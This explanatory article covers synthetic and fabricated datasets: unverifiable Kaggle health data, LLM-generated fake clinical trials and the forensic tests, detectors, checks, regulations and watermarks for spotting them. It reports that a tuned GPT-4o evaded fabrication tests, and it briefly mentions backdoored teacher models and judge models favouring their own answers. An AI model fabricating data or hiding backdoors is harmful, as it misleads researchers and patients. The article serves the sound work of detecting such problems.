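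Developers usually judge a prediction model's reliability by testing it on a held-back part of the dataset. Suppose the creator of an invented file recorded a stroke for nearly every patient over 60 with high blood sugar. A model would learn this rule and score well on the held-back rows, which follow it too, even if the model were useless for real patients. Similarly, the classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures recognised new pictures from the same generator but few real photographs. Its researchers knew that the training pictures were synthetic and tested it on real ones. A developer who believes an invented file is real may see no need for a separate test on real data.

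### Two health datasets of unknown origin

Many developers get their data from Kaggle, a website owned by Google where anyone can upload a dataset. Alexander Gibson, a PhD student at the Queensland University of Technology, was looking there for research data when he found many health datasets with no information about their source.

Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two large, widely used datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. They checked the documentation against nine items on data sources from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for clinical prediction models. According to QUT (2026), the datasets met none of the nine. Their pages had no information on when, where, why or how anyone had collected the data.

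The data also looked suspicious. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that the datasets contained thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values. Real medical records usually have many gaps, because patients miss appointments and doctors order different tests for different people.

These signs do not prove that someone invented the data. Duplicates can result from a copying error, and an uploader may have removed incomplete records. The researchers also became more cautious. Duke AI Health's *Friday Roundup* (2026) quotes a preprint in which they called the datasets "likely to be simulated or fabricated". In the abstract of the journal version, published in June 2026, they say only that they could not verify the datasets' authenticity. In either case, a developer has no good reason to treat the rows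 as records of real patients.

Duplicates can inflate a model's test score even when the data is real. Suppose a model is right about 75% of new patients but remembers the answer for any record it has already seen. If 40% of the test records have an exact copy in the training data, its measured accuracy will be

$$0.4 \times 100\% + 0.6 \times 75\% = 85\%$$

### From a file to a clinic

Gibson and colleagues traced the datasets through the medical literature. The table combines figures from their abstract and from The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*.

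| Use of the datasets or models | Number |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed studies that built prediction models from the datasets | 125, from 32 countries |
| Models with evidence of use in clinical practice | 3 |
| Further models built into computer or phone tools | 11 |
| Tools still open to the public | 2, both stroke risk calculators |
| Medical device patents citing one of the models | 1 |
| Review articles citing the models | 86 |

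About 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. One article stated that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that its model had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and a third that its model was being introduced at a local heart clinic. These are the articles' own claims, and they do not show how many patients the models affected or whether any were harmed.

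Several authors named a source for the stroke data, but their accounts conflicted. Two papers mentioned clinics in Bangladesh, one mentioned volunteers and another mentioned health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. Adrian Barnett, a statistician on Gibson's team, told Retraction Watch that most of these authors were "clearly lying".

Each new paper also made the data look more respectable. When Gibson and Barnett questioned one study on a public forum, its corresponding author replied with a list of 25 other articles that had used the same dataset. In July 2026, a preprint defended its choice of the stroke dataset by calling it widely adopted and noting that more than 100 articles had used it. That figure came from the work in which Gibson's team had warned against the data.

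Review articles can hide the problem further, which Barnett compares to laundering. A doctor who reads a review sees the models' accuracy alongside results from other studies, and would have to look up the original papers to find out where the data came from.

### Retractions and Kaggle's reply

By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles that used the two datasets, according to QUT. One was the study whose author had cited 25 others. *Scientific Reports* retracted it because the authors could not provide information about the data's origin or accuracy. Gibson and Barnett want journals to attach a warning to all the remaining articles, and want the online tools taken down until someone can confirm where the data came from.

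Kaggle replied that the datasets did not break its terms of service and that it relies on users to describe what they upload. A spokesperson said synthetic data was "entirely legitimate" on the site but was meant for benchmarking and development, not as primary evidence for medical research or decisions.

Kaggle has a point, since an artificial stroke dataset is reasonable to practise on. But users can follow this advice only if they know which datasets are artificial, and neither of these came with that information. A Kaggle representative told Gibson the company was working on better ways to highlight synthetic data. At the end of July, the stroke dataset was still online and people were still training models on it.

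### Real pictures with false labels

A dataset can be misleading even if every picture in it is a real photograph. Another Kaggle collection was presented as showing 1,024 different stroke patients. It included repeated pictures of George Clooney and Angelina Jolie, and one of Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. Many of the other pictures showed people with Bell's palsy, a form of facial paralysis not caused by stroke. Researchers used the collection to train a model for detecting strokes in real time, and published the results in *Scientific Reports* in December 2025.

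Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) describes how Barnett got the collection removed. He first told Kaggle that the images were scientifically worthless, without success. He then matched four of them to an article in a Canadian dental journal and alerted the journal. Kaggle took the collection down after the journal complained about copyright. *Scientific Reports* retracted the study in June 2026, but at least two other papers published that year had used the same images.

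In other studies, the missing information is what the model is supposed to predict. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) reports that more than a dozen papers since 2023 have claimed to predict blood type from the shape of a fingerprint. The fingerprint images they used seem never to have come with blood type data. If someone assigned the blood types at random, a model would have nothing to learn, and a high score on new fingerprints would point to a fault in the test, such as copies of the same fingerprint appearing in both the training and the test data.

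It is unclear how common such datasets are. Kaggle hosts more than 550,000 datasets, and Gibson and Barnett found these problems in the few they examined. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether the problem is widespread or those few were unusual.

### A clinical trial that never happened

In 2023, the ophthalmologists Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare showed that GPT-4 could generate fake clinical trial results. They asked for data comparing two kinds of cornea transplant, and GPT-4 produced a table of patients whose results favoured the operation they had chosen. A news story in *Nature* about the experiment included a warning that any researcher could now very easily create measurements of patients who did not exist.

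Matthias Wjst disputed this on his blog. In *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, he examined the invented trial with a short program and listed seven flaws:

1. No values were missing.
2. Some patient IDs appeared twice in a way that made no sense.
3. Patients' names did not match their sex.
4. The distribution of ages was unnatural, with many patients aged exactly 17.
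5. The dates of surgery were unevenly spread and included weekends, when hospitals do not normally schedule such operations.
6. A measure of eyesight took only five different values.
7. The second and third digits of some measurements were not random enough.

Wjst also pointed out that an investigator could check for a trial registry entry, written procedures and a backup copy of the data, none of which a fake trial would have. Still, parts of the dataset looked convincing to him. Most measurements followed a bell curve, and he saw nothing unusual in how complications were distributed between the two operations.

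Wjst later joined the ophthalmologists for a larger experiment. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, had GPT-4o generate twelve datasets for three fictional eye studies. They ran 304 forensic tests on these datasets and found 103 signs of fabrication, a rate of 33.9%. The most notable were:

| Sign of fabrication | Times found |
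|---|---|
| Names that did not match the patient's gender | 12 |
| First visits at a weekend | 12 |
| Very weak correlations between measurements | 12 |
| Ages calculated incorrectly | 9 |
| Repetitive last digits | 7 |
| Suspiciously shaped distributions | 6 |
| Lack of uniformity | 4 |

The researchers then built a customised version of GPT-4o to avoid such signs and had it generate twelve more datasets. This time the same number of tests found only 14 signs, a rate of 4.6%. Four of the twelve datasets passed the analysis as authentic.

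Even real data fails some tests by chance. Each dataset faced about 25 tests, so if each test wrongly flagged real data 5% of the time, a real dataset would average about 1.3 flags. The improved fakes averaged 1.2. The comparison is rough because some tests, such as those checking whether a patient's age is correct, should almost never flag a real record.

Wjst's objection was therefore right about the first dataset but no longer holds for carefully made ones. He is still right about looking beyond the table, because improving the numbers does not create a registry entry or a hospital's backup files.

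### Generated patients compared with real ones

The fictional eye studies had no real patients to compare with the invented ones. Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, compared invented patients with the records of 6,166 people who had surgery at a hospital in Seoul. They aimed to produce openly labelled synthetic data for research and training.

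The researchers first described 13 columns to GPT-4o, such as age and type of operation, and asked it to generate records for 6,166 patients. For a second dataset, they also supplied averages, standard deviations, ranges and percentages from the real records.

| | Real patients | Generated from descriptions | Generated from statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of operation | 2.27 hours | 6.46 hours | 2.33 hours |
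| Average weight | 61.8 kg | 97.4 kg | 61.7 kg |
| Average body mass index (BMI) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 23.6 |
| Patients with diabetes | 10.4% | 49.9% | 10.5% |
| Patients who had a transfusion during surgery | 5.3% | 50.2% | 5.1% |
| Columns with no significant difference from the real data | | 2 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

One of the matching columns in each generated dataset was the case number, which simply counts from 1 to 6,166.

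The first dataset had no impossible values, but the patients were implausible as a group. Almost a fifth were in a category for people unlikely to survive without the operation, and nobody in the real data was in that category. GPT-4o seems to have put about the same number of patients in each category and drawn each measurement evenly between a minimum and a maximum. For example, weights ranged from 45 to 149 kg, and their average was close to the midpoint of 97 kg.

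The second dataset was much more convincing, but the match in 12 columns is weaker evidence of realism than it seems, because GPT-4o had received the real averages and percentages and only had to reproduce them. The researchers also compared each column separately, which cannot show whether the relationships between columns are realistic.

BMI was the only column that did not match the real data, which suggests that the generated heights and weights did not fit together. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and GPT-4o calculated it correctly from each patient's height and weight. Taller people tend to weigh more, which limits how much BMI varies. The published confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 3.6 for the real patients and 5.2 for the generated ones. If height and weight were unrelated, the generated dataset's figures for them would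 give an average BMI of about 23.6 and a standard deviation of about 5, close to the dataset's actual values. GPT-4o therefore probably drew heights and weights independently, so a plot of one against the other would have exposed the dataset as fake.

GPT-4o came out in 2024, so neither of these studies shows what newer models can do.

### What forensic tests look for

Some tests count digits. In many collections of numbers that range from small to very large, the first digit is *d* with probability

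$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1+\frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in many real datasets begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. This is because going from 1,000 to 2,000 takes a 100% increase, but going from 8,000 to 9,000 takes only 12.5%. People who invent numbers may use the first digits too evenly. The law does not apply when the values lie in a narrow range. For example, nearly all adult heights in centimetres begin with 1, whether they are real or invented.

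Last digits are more useful for medical measurements. If a scale shows weight to a tenth of a kilogram, each final digit should appear about equally often. With 300 values, the expected count is 30 per digit, and the usual test adds up the differences between this and the observed counts $O_d$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{d=0}^{9}\frac{(O_d-30)^2}{30}$$

Suppose someone inventing weights avoids round numbers, so that only 15 values end in 0 and 15 end in 5, with the rest spread evenly over the other digits. The sum is 18.75. Random digits give a sum above 16.9 only 5% of the time, so the test would flag the data. But it would also flag real blood pressure readings that a nurse had rounded to the nearest 10.

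Other tests examine how columns relate to each other. Bradshaw and Payne studied copy numbers, or how many copies of a gene a tumour contains. Neighbouring genes usually gain or lose copies together, and in 100 real tumour samples one such pair had a perfect correlation of 1.0. When the researchers made fake samples by choosing a value for each gene separately, the correlation disappeared.

Investigators also look for data that is too tidy. Real studies have missing values, extreme cases and groups of uneven size, while invented ones may have none of these. In GPT-4o's first set of surgical patients, about half had diabetes and about half received a transfusion, which would look suspicious to anyone who knew how rare transfusions are.

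### How well trained detectors work

A machine learning model can combine many such clues. Bradshaw and Payne made fake tumour samples in three ways and trained five kinds of detector to tell them from real ones. Each test set had 50 real samples and 25 fakes, so a detector that labelled every sample real would score 67%. The table shows average accuracy over 50 repetitions for detectors that used measurements of 17,156 genes.

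| Detector | Random values within each gene's range | Values picked from real samples, gene by gene | Values estimated from other genes and samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 97% | 70% | 100% |
| Support vector machine | 98% | 67% | 100% |
| Gradient boosting | 92% | 74% | 100% |
| Naive Bayes | 88% | 58% | 66% |
| Nearest neighbours | 72% | 67% | 100% |

The fakes in the middle column were the hardest to detect because every value came from a real tumour. The nearest-neighbours detector classified all of them as real. But these fakes had lost the correlation between neighbouring genes, so a biologist who checked that one pair could have noticed the problem.

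The estimated values largely preserved this correlation and seemed closer to the real data, but four of the five detectors identified them every time. Detectors that used only the frequencies of the first two digits after the decimal point did better overall, with accuracies of 82% to 100%.

These results probably overstate how well the detectors would work in a real investigation, because each detector was trained on labelled fakes made in the same way as those in its test. An investigator with a suspicious dataset does not know how it might have been fabricated and may have no confirmed fakes to train a detector on.

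### Why passing the tests proves little

A pass should reassure an investigator only to the extent that real datasets pass more often than invented ones. Bradshaw and Payne cite research in which about 2% of authors admitted to fabricating data. For illustration, suppose that 20 of 1,000 datasets are fabricated and 95% of the real ones pass.

| Share of fabricated datasets that pass | Fabricated datasets among those that pass | Chance that a dataset that passed is fabricated |
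|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 of 935 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 18 of 949 | 1.9% |

Passing a test reduces suspicion to about a fifth of its earlier level in the first case, but barely changes it in the second. The second case is more realistic for a determined fabricator, who can run published tests before anyone else sees the data.

A failed test doesn't prove fraud either. In the first case, the tests would flag 16 fabricated datasets and 49 real ones, so about three quarters of those flagged would be real. An investigator should therefore ask for the original records before accusing anyone.

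Forensic tests also cannot detect a false description of genuine data. The photographs of people with Bell's palsy would pass any test for generated images because they are real. Barnett found the problem by searching for the pictures online and reading the sources where they first appeared.

### Microscope images and survey answers

People are no better than statistical tests at recognising good fakes. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (Reeves-McLaren, 2026) describes a survey in which 250 scientists judged unlabelled real and AI-generated microscope images. Experts' accuracy was 40% to 51%, no better than guessing. The survey team had shown that someone could make such images in under an hour with commercial tools. A reviewer who sees only a paper's images therefore has little chance of spotting a careful fake.

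Invented results can also end up in the training data of scientific AI models. Reeves-McLaren reports that about 800 fabricated papers on crystal structures, all from one paper mill (a business that sells fake research), passed peer review at several major publishers. In a separate analysis of 1,292 retracted chemistry papers, 58.5% were retracted for misconduct. Many of the retracted papers remain in databases that developers use to train models for discovering new materials.

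Reeves-McLaren argues that scientists should rely on the raw files from their instruments. A published X-ray diffraction pattern, which shows how a material scatters X-rays, may be only two columns of numbers. The raw file from a large research facility also records the beam's energy, the detector's calibration, the time of each measurement and many other settings. These details have to agree with each other and with the state of the machine on that day, which outsiders rarely know in detail. The argument is plausible, but the article reports no attempt to forge such a file.

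Online surveys have no comparable raw file. A researcher often receives only answers from strangers, and a language model can write those answers. Generated opinions may vary too little, as Wu and Khatua found when they compared generated Reddit replies with real ones. This low variation could help expose a survey in which most answers are generated, but it would be much harder to detect if only a few were.

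## Checks before a synthetic dataset is used

A careful user starts with checks that need only the dataset's documentation, then examines the records, and leaves checks that require a training run until last. The table is a rough guide, based on the experiments described so far, to how often each check would reveal each flaw.

| Check | Wrong records | Lost variation | Missing or misweighted groups | Manipulation | Fabrication |
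|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often |
| Rules and labels | Often | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Reading a few examples | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Comparing distributions with real data | Sometimes | Often | Often | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Training on synthetic, testing on real | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Often |
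| Testing the teacher | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |

### Provenance

The user should first find out which real records the data came from, what generated it and how it was changed afterwards. For a generator fitted to patient records, this includes the number of patients, the hospital and the years the records cover. For a language model, it includes the exact version, the prompts, the sampling settings and the rules for discarding output. A low sampling temperature suggests, even before anyone inspects the records, that the data may lack variation.

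Cofone and colleagues divide synthetic data into three types, and each calls for different checks. Developers make transformed data by altering collected records while preserving chosen statistics, so the user needs to know which ones were preserved. Transformed data keeps any gaps in the original sample and adds its own distortions. Developers create augmented data to represent the world better than the collected records, so the user should ask what they assumed about the missing cases. Simulated data depends almost entirely on assumptions, so the user needs evidence that they hold.

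Checking a dataset's documentation takes little effort if the developer kept records, and it would have ruled out the stroke and diabetes datasets from Kaggle. But documentation can be false, and even accurate documentation does not show that the data is good.

Many developers keep few records of their synthetic data. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 AI practitioners and 10 specialists in responsible AI from 14 organisations in the United States. The practitioners rarely prioritised documentation, and some thought their code or prompts were enough. One described several failed attempts to document synthetic data better while working quickly. But a saved prompt does not show which outputs the developer discarded, and a company can change a model without changing its name.

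### Rules and labels

A program can compare every record with a data dictionary, which lists each column's format, permitted range and categories. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission recommends this in its *Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* (2024, revised July 2026). The check takes little effort and finds impossible values such as a negative age. The dictionary should also include rules that link columns, since generated tables often break them.

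Rule-based checks usually miss wrong labels, so people need to relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels. If they disagree with 10 of 200 labels, the error rate is about 5%, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. They should also count how often each wrong label replaced each right one. If most of the ten errors are the same substitution, the cause is probably systematic, and adding more data will not remove it.

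One practitioner in Kapania and colleagues' study, who worked on medical images, asked a resident doctor to judge whether the synthetic ones were realistic. Expert labelling like this is expensive. Another team treated records as high quality if the model that generated them gave a confidence score above 90%, but recognised that this was circular. A separate verifier model is cheaper than a doctor but can make the same mistakes as the generator.

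### Why reading examples is not enough

Most practitioners in the study checked synthetic data by reading some of it, which they called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". This can find obvious failures. One participant wanted a model to write test prompts about different social and cultural identities, but found that all the responses were about tacos. The instructions had accidentally included an example that mentioned Mexican food, which overrode the rest.

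Reading a sample of records is much less useful for finding what a dataset lacks than for finding common errors. If 5% of the records contain an obvious error, a reviewer who reads 50 has a 92% chance of seeing at least one. But if a group makes up 1% of the dataset, as it should, the reviewer still has a 61% chance of seeing no records from it, so its absence from the sample is weak evidence that the dataset lacks it.

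Lost variation is hard to see in individual records. A synthetic patient with average blood pressure looks normal, and the problem appears only when someone counts the extreme cases in the whole dataset.

The practitioners knew that reading examples gave inconsistent results, especially when different people did it. One said colleagues did not want to validate data because everything was urgent. The interviews took place between May and August 2024, so practice may have changed since, and they mostly concerned text.

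### Comparing distributions

To find flaws in the dataset as a whole, the user needs to compare it with real data. One common measure is the Hellinger distance. If a category has share $p_i$ in the real data and $q_i$ in the synthetic data, the distance $H$ is given by

$$H^2 = \frac12\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. *SynQP* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a rule of thumb that a distance below 0.1 is an excellent match and one below 0.2 is generally acceptable.

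A good overall score can hide a large loss in a small group. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.7 cut a group's share from 10% to 4.2%. The Hellinger distance for that change is only 0.08, which would count as an excellent match even though the group lost more than half its share. The user should therefore compare each group's share directly, then compare averages, spreads and labels within each group.

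Comparing columns one at a time misses broken relationships between them, such as heights paired with implausible weights. Correlations between pairs of columns can reveal these. The density and coverage metrics can show whether synthetic records crowd into part of the real data's range. A classifier trained to separate real from synthetic records can detect further differences, but it may rely on an irrelevant one, such as the file format.

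Practitioners without real data often counted repeats instead. One called the generator a thousand times and counted the redundant results. But a thousand differently worded descriptions of 60-year-old men would pass this test while leaving out everyone else. Removing near duplicates is still worthwhile, but Lago and colleagues often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much text as they needed, partly because their filter rejected so much of it.

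The main difficulty in comparing the distributions of synthetic and real data is obtaining representative real records that identify the groups. If the real sample has the same gaps as the synthetic data, the comparison will not reveal them. It may also miss a backdoor that affects only a few records.

### Restoring missing categories and removing near copies

Yavo and colleagues tested two repairs that can be used after any tabular generator. The first restores categories that are in the real data but missing from the synthetic data. A program copies the generator, freezes its lower layers and retrains the rest on real rows from the missing category. If there are fewer than ten such rows, it adds random ones to reach ten. The adapted copy generates ten new rows, which replace rows containing the column's most common value. The program repeats this until every category appears.

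The repair does not ensure that a category has the right share. A category with a 0.5% share should have 150 rows in a file of 30,000 records, so ten would be far too few. The published algorithm also checks one column at a time, so it could miss the absence of young women with a particular disease if the file contained other young patients, other women and other people with the disease.

The second repair replaces synthetic records that are so close to real ones that they might reveal someone's details. The program measures the distance from each real record to its nearest real neighbour, and treats a synthetic record as unsafe if it is closer to the real record than that. It replaces the worst cases with new synthetic records until the share of unsafe records falls below a chosen threshold.

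At thresholds of roughly 0.2 to 0.35, these repairs reduced a standard measure of the difference between real and synthetic categories by up to 36%, according to the paper's abstract. A combined measure of how well the data preserved relationships between columns improved by 10% to 14%. The performance of models trained on the data changed by about 1% at most. Moderate filtering generally helped CTGAN's output, but stricter filtering made TVAE's credit and census data less realistic.

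The filter conflicts with coverage. The distances around the real records define the same balls as the coverage formula with *k* = 1, so removing every unsafe record would reduce coverage to zero. Even new real records would often fail the test. With one continuous measurement and a large sample, about three quarters would be inside at least one ball. A threshold of 0.25 would therefore push synthetic values further from the real ones than independent real values would be. This may help explain why Yavo and colleagues found that very tight thresholds could distort the tails.

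The filter gives no formal privacy guarantee, and it hardly changed the success of attacks that infer a person's hidden attributes. A check for exact copies is weaker still. Hu and colleagues estimated the risk of identifying people from CTGAN's output at 0.049 when they counted only exact matches, and at 0.132 when they allowed small numerical differences. The European Medicines Agency and Health Canada use a limit of 0.09 for clinical data, so the same file could pass or fail depending on how much difference the check allows.

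### Testing on held-out real data

PDPC suggests setting aside part of the real data, for example 20%, before fitting the generator. That part can then serve as the test set for comparing models trained on synthetic data with models trained on real data.

A synthetic test set cannot replace real records, because it may contain the same errors as the training data. Suppose a generator always mislabels one type of request, which makes up 10% of real requests. A student model that learns the generator's labels perfectly will score 100% on test data from the same generator and 90% on real requests. A synthetic test set can also omit the groups for whom the model works badly.

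Practitioners in Kapania and colleagues' study sometimes used the same or similar models to produce both training and test data, or to both write test questions and score the answers. One warned that GPT-4 might favour its own answers when acting as the judge. Practitioners still had reasons to use synthetic tests, since some teams had only a few weeks to write thousands of prompts and score the answers.

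A model trained on synthetic data can also score well on real data even when the synthetic data matches the real distribution poorly. Hu and colleagues compared three generators, using an artificial population of 10,000 people in place of real patients. They measured utility as the AUC of a simple classifier trained on the synthetic data. They repeated the experiment after adding heavy noise to the generators' training data to protect privacy.

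| Generator | Average Hellinger distance | Utility | Distance with noise | Utility with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula (a statistical method) | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| CTGAN | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| TVAE | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

Without noise, the Gaussian copula and TVAE had the same utility, although TVAE's distributions were much further from those of the original population. The details that TVAE got wrong evidently did not matter for the classifier, but they might matter for another task.

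Developers can make this problem worse by tuning a generator to do well on the test. Yavo and colleagues tried 50 settings for each combination of generator and dataset and kept the one with the smallest gap between results from training on real data and on synthetic data. This method favors settings that produce useful data for one prediction task, even if the generator doesn't preserve rare patients. Some classifiers performed better when trained on the study's heavily smoothed cardiovascular data than on real data.

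The test requires labelled real records and at least one training run. The user should also report results for each group, with enough people in each to give a meaningful score.

### Judging data by how a model learns from it

A single accuracy score does not show which records are helping. Lago and colleagues examined individual records by following a model's predictions during training. If the model gives the correct label a probability $p_t$ at step $t$ of $T$, the record's confidence $\gamma$ and variability $\sigma$ are

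$$\gamma = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-\gamma)^2}$$

A third measure, correctness, is the share of steps at which the model's top choice matches the dataset's label. The table gives invented examples of an easy, an ambiguous and a hard record.

| Record | Probability of its label at four steps | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
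| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.70, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Hard | 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The researchers compared synthetic and human-written datasets of the same size. For judging sentiment and identifying parts of speech, data from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had a mix of easy, ambiguous and hard records similar to that of the human data. The model's emotion data had no hard records. The lack of easy records among its parse trees suggests that the trees were poorly labelled. A parser trained on trees from the 12-billion-parameter version scored 24.9%, compared with 93.2% for one trained on trees from the human dataset.

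Changing the prompt had no consistent effect on these patterns, even when the researchers asked for ambiguous examples. How easy a record was to learn also varied more between models for synthetic data than for human data, so a selection made with one model may suit another less well.

The researchers then tried using the measurements to select training data. The table gives accuracy on human-written test sentences with five possible sentiments.

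| Training records | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40.7% | 43.0% | 40.4% | 38.3% | 58.1% |
| Random third | 37.0% | 17.6% | 37.0% | 38.7% | 54.2% |
| Third with highest confidence | 17.6% | 38.6% | 28.9% | 19.9% | 56.5% |
| Third with highest correctness | 39.0% | 38.3% | 35.5% | 42.4% | 59.3% |

Selecting the easiest records worked for human data but reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing for Llama and Gemma. Selecting by correctness was more reliable, though it beat the full synthetic dataset only for Gemma. The method is useful for diagnosis when a developer has human data to compare with. A hard record may have a wrong label or show a rare case, so someone has to examine it before deciding whether to remove it.

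### Testing the teacher's behaviour

If a language model generated the data, the user should also test that model by asking it questions, since its hidden traits can remain in the data after filtering. The questions should cover subjects unrelated to the dataset, and the model should have the same system prompt as in the generation run. Comparing its answers with those of the unmodified base model can show what someone added to it.

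If the teacher model gives no harmful answers to 300 varied questions, its rate of harmful answers on similar questions is probably below 1%. This does not rule out a backdoor that responds to one particular name, unless a question happens to include that name. The test requires a few hundred answers and someone to judge them, and a person who has only downloaded the dataset may not have access to the teacher. Choosing a student with a different base model from the teacher's reduces the risk of passing on some hidden signals, but not biases in the meaning of the text.

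Testing also helps developers choose a teacher model. Most practitioners in Kapania and colleagues' study used whichever model was available or had the best reputation, and one said their team had always assumed the newest model would be best. The experiments with image generators and rephrased web pages do not support that assumption. A developer can generate a small dataset with each candidate and test it on real data. Two of the practitioners checked their generated data in much the same way.

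Safety training can also make a teacher model unsuitable. One practitioner used a model to play a user trying to elicit stereotypes from a second model. When the second model refused, the first congratulated it, which ruined the test.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets data requirements for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and education. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data, whether real or synthetic, to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also consider the data's origin, possible biases and gaps.

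These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The amending law also affects comparisons between groups. It allows developers to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, cannot do this effectively, and they must record why they needed the sensitive data (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law extends this permission beyond providers of high-risk systems. The condition on using sensitive data may be hard to apply, because a developer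 could need real records to check whether synthetic ones represent a group well enough to reveal bias.

Companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text already have a separate duty to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the starting dates as 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for those already on the market. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that the European Commission has published guidelines and that there is a voluntary code of practice on marking. The duty does not clearly cover someone who uploads a generated table of patients without saying that it is artificial.

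Singapore's PDPC guide recommends five steps: understand the source data, prepare it, generate the synthetic data, assess whether anyone could identify real people from it, and manage the remaining risks. It also recommends labelling synthetic files so that staff do not confuse them with real ones. The guide focuses on privacy in tables, and some of its advice can conflict with accuracy. For example, it suggests removing outliers if the purpose does not require them, which protects unusual people but also removes part of the distribution's tail. *Challenges And Risks in Synthetic Data*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, warns that improving one property of a dataset often makes another worse and recommends weighing the properties together.

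### Watermarks and AI detectors

GovTech also recommends watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to generated content. In one common design for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model favours one half. Ordinary text uses the favoured half about 50% of the time. If watermarked text uses it 70% of the time, a detector that examines $T$ words can calculate

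$$z = \frac{0.7-0.5}{0.5/\sqrt{T}} = 0.4\sqrt{T}$$

For 200 words, *z* is about 5.7, which would almost never happen by chance. For 25 words it is only 2, which ordinary text would reach about 2% of the time. Rewriting also weakens the signal. Replacing three quarters of the 200 words lowers the favoured share to about 55% and *z* to 1.4. Developers who rephrase web pages for training could therefore remove watermarks without intending to.

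A watermark of this kind also needs some freedom in the choice of words, so it works poorly for a column of numbers or a short factual answer. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

Detectors that look for signs of AI writing do not need a watermark, but they make mistakes. If few of the documents are AI-generated, a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of the human-written ones can still flag more human documents than generated ones. Deleting every flagged document could also remove unusual human writing, though how often this happens depends on the detector.

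Neither method shows whether a record is accurate. Someone can make up spreadsheet numbers without AI, and a correctly watermarked caption may be a better label than the human one it replaced. A signed provenance record can identify the source, the generator and later changes, but users have to trust whoever signed it, and the provenance information is lost if someone copies the data without it.
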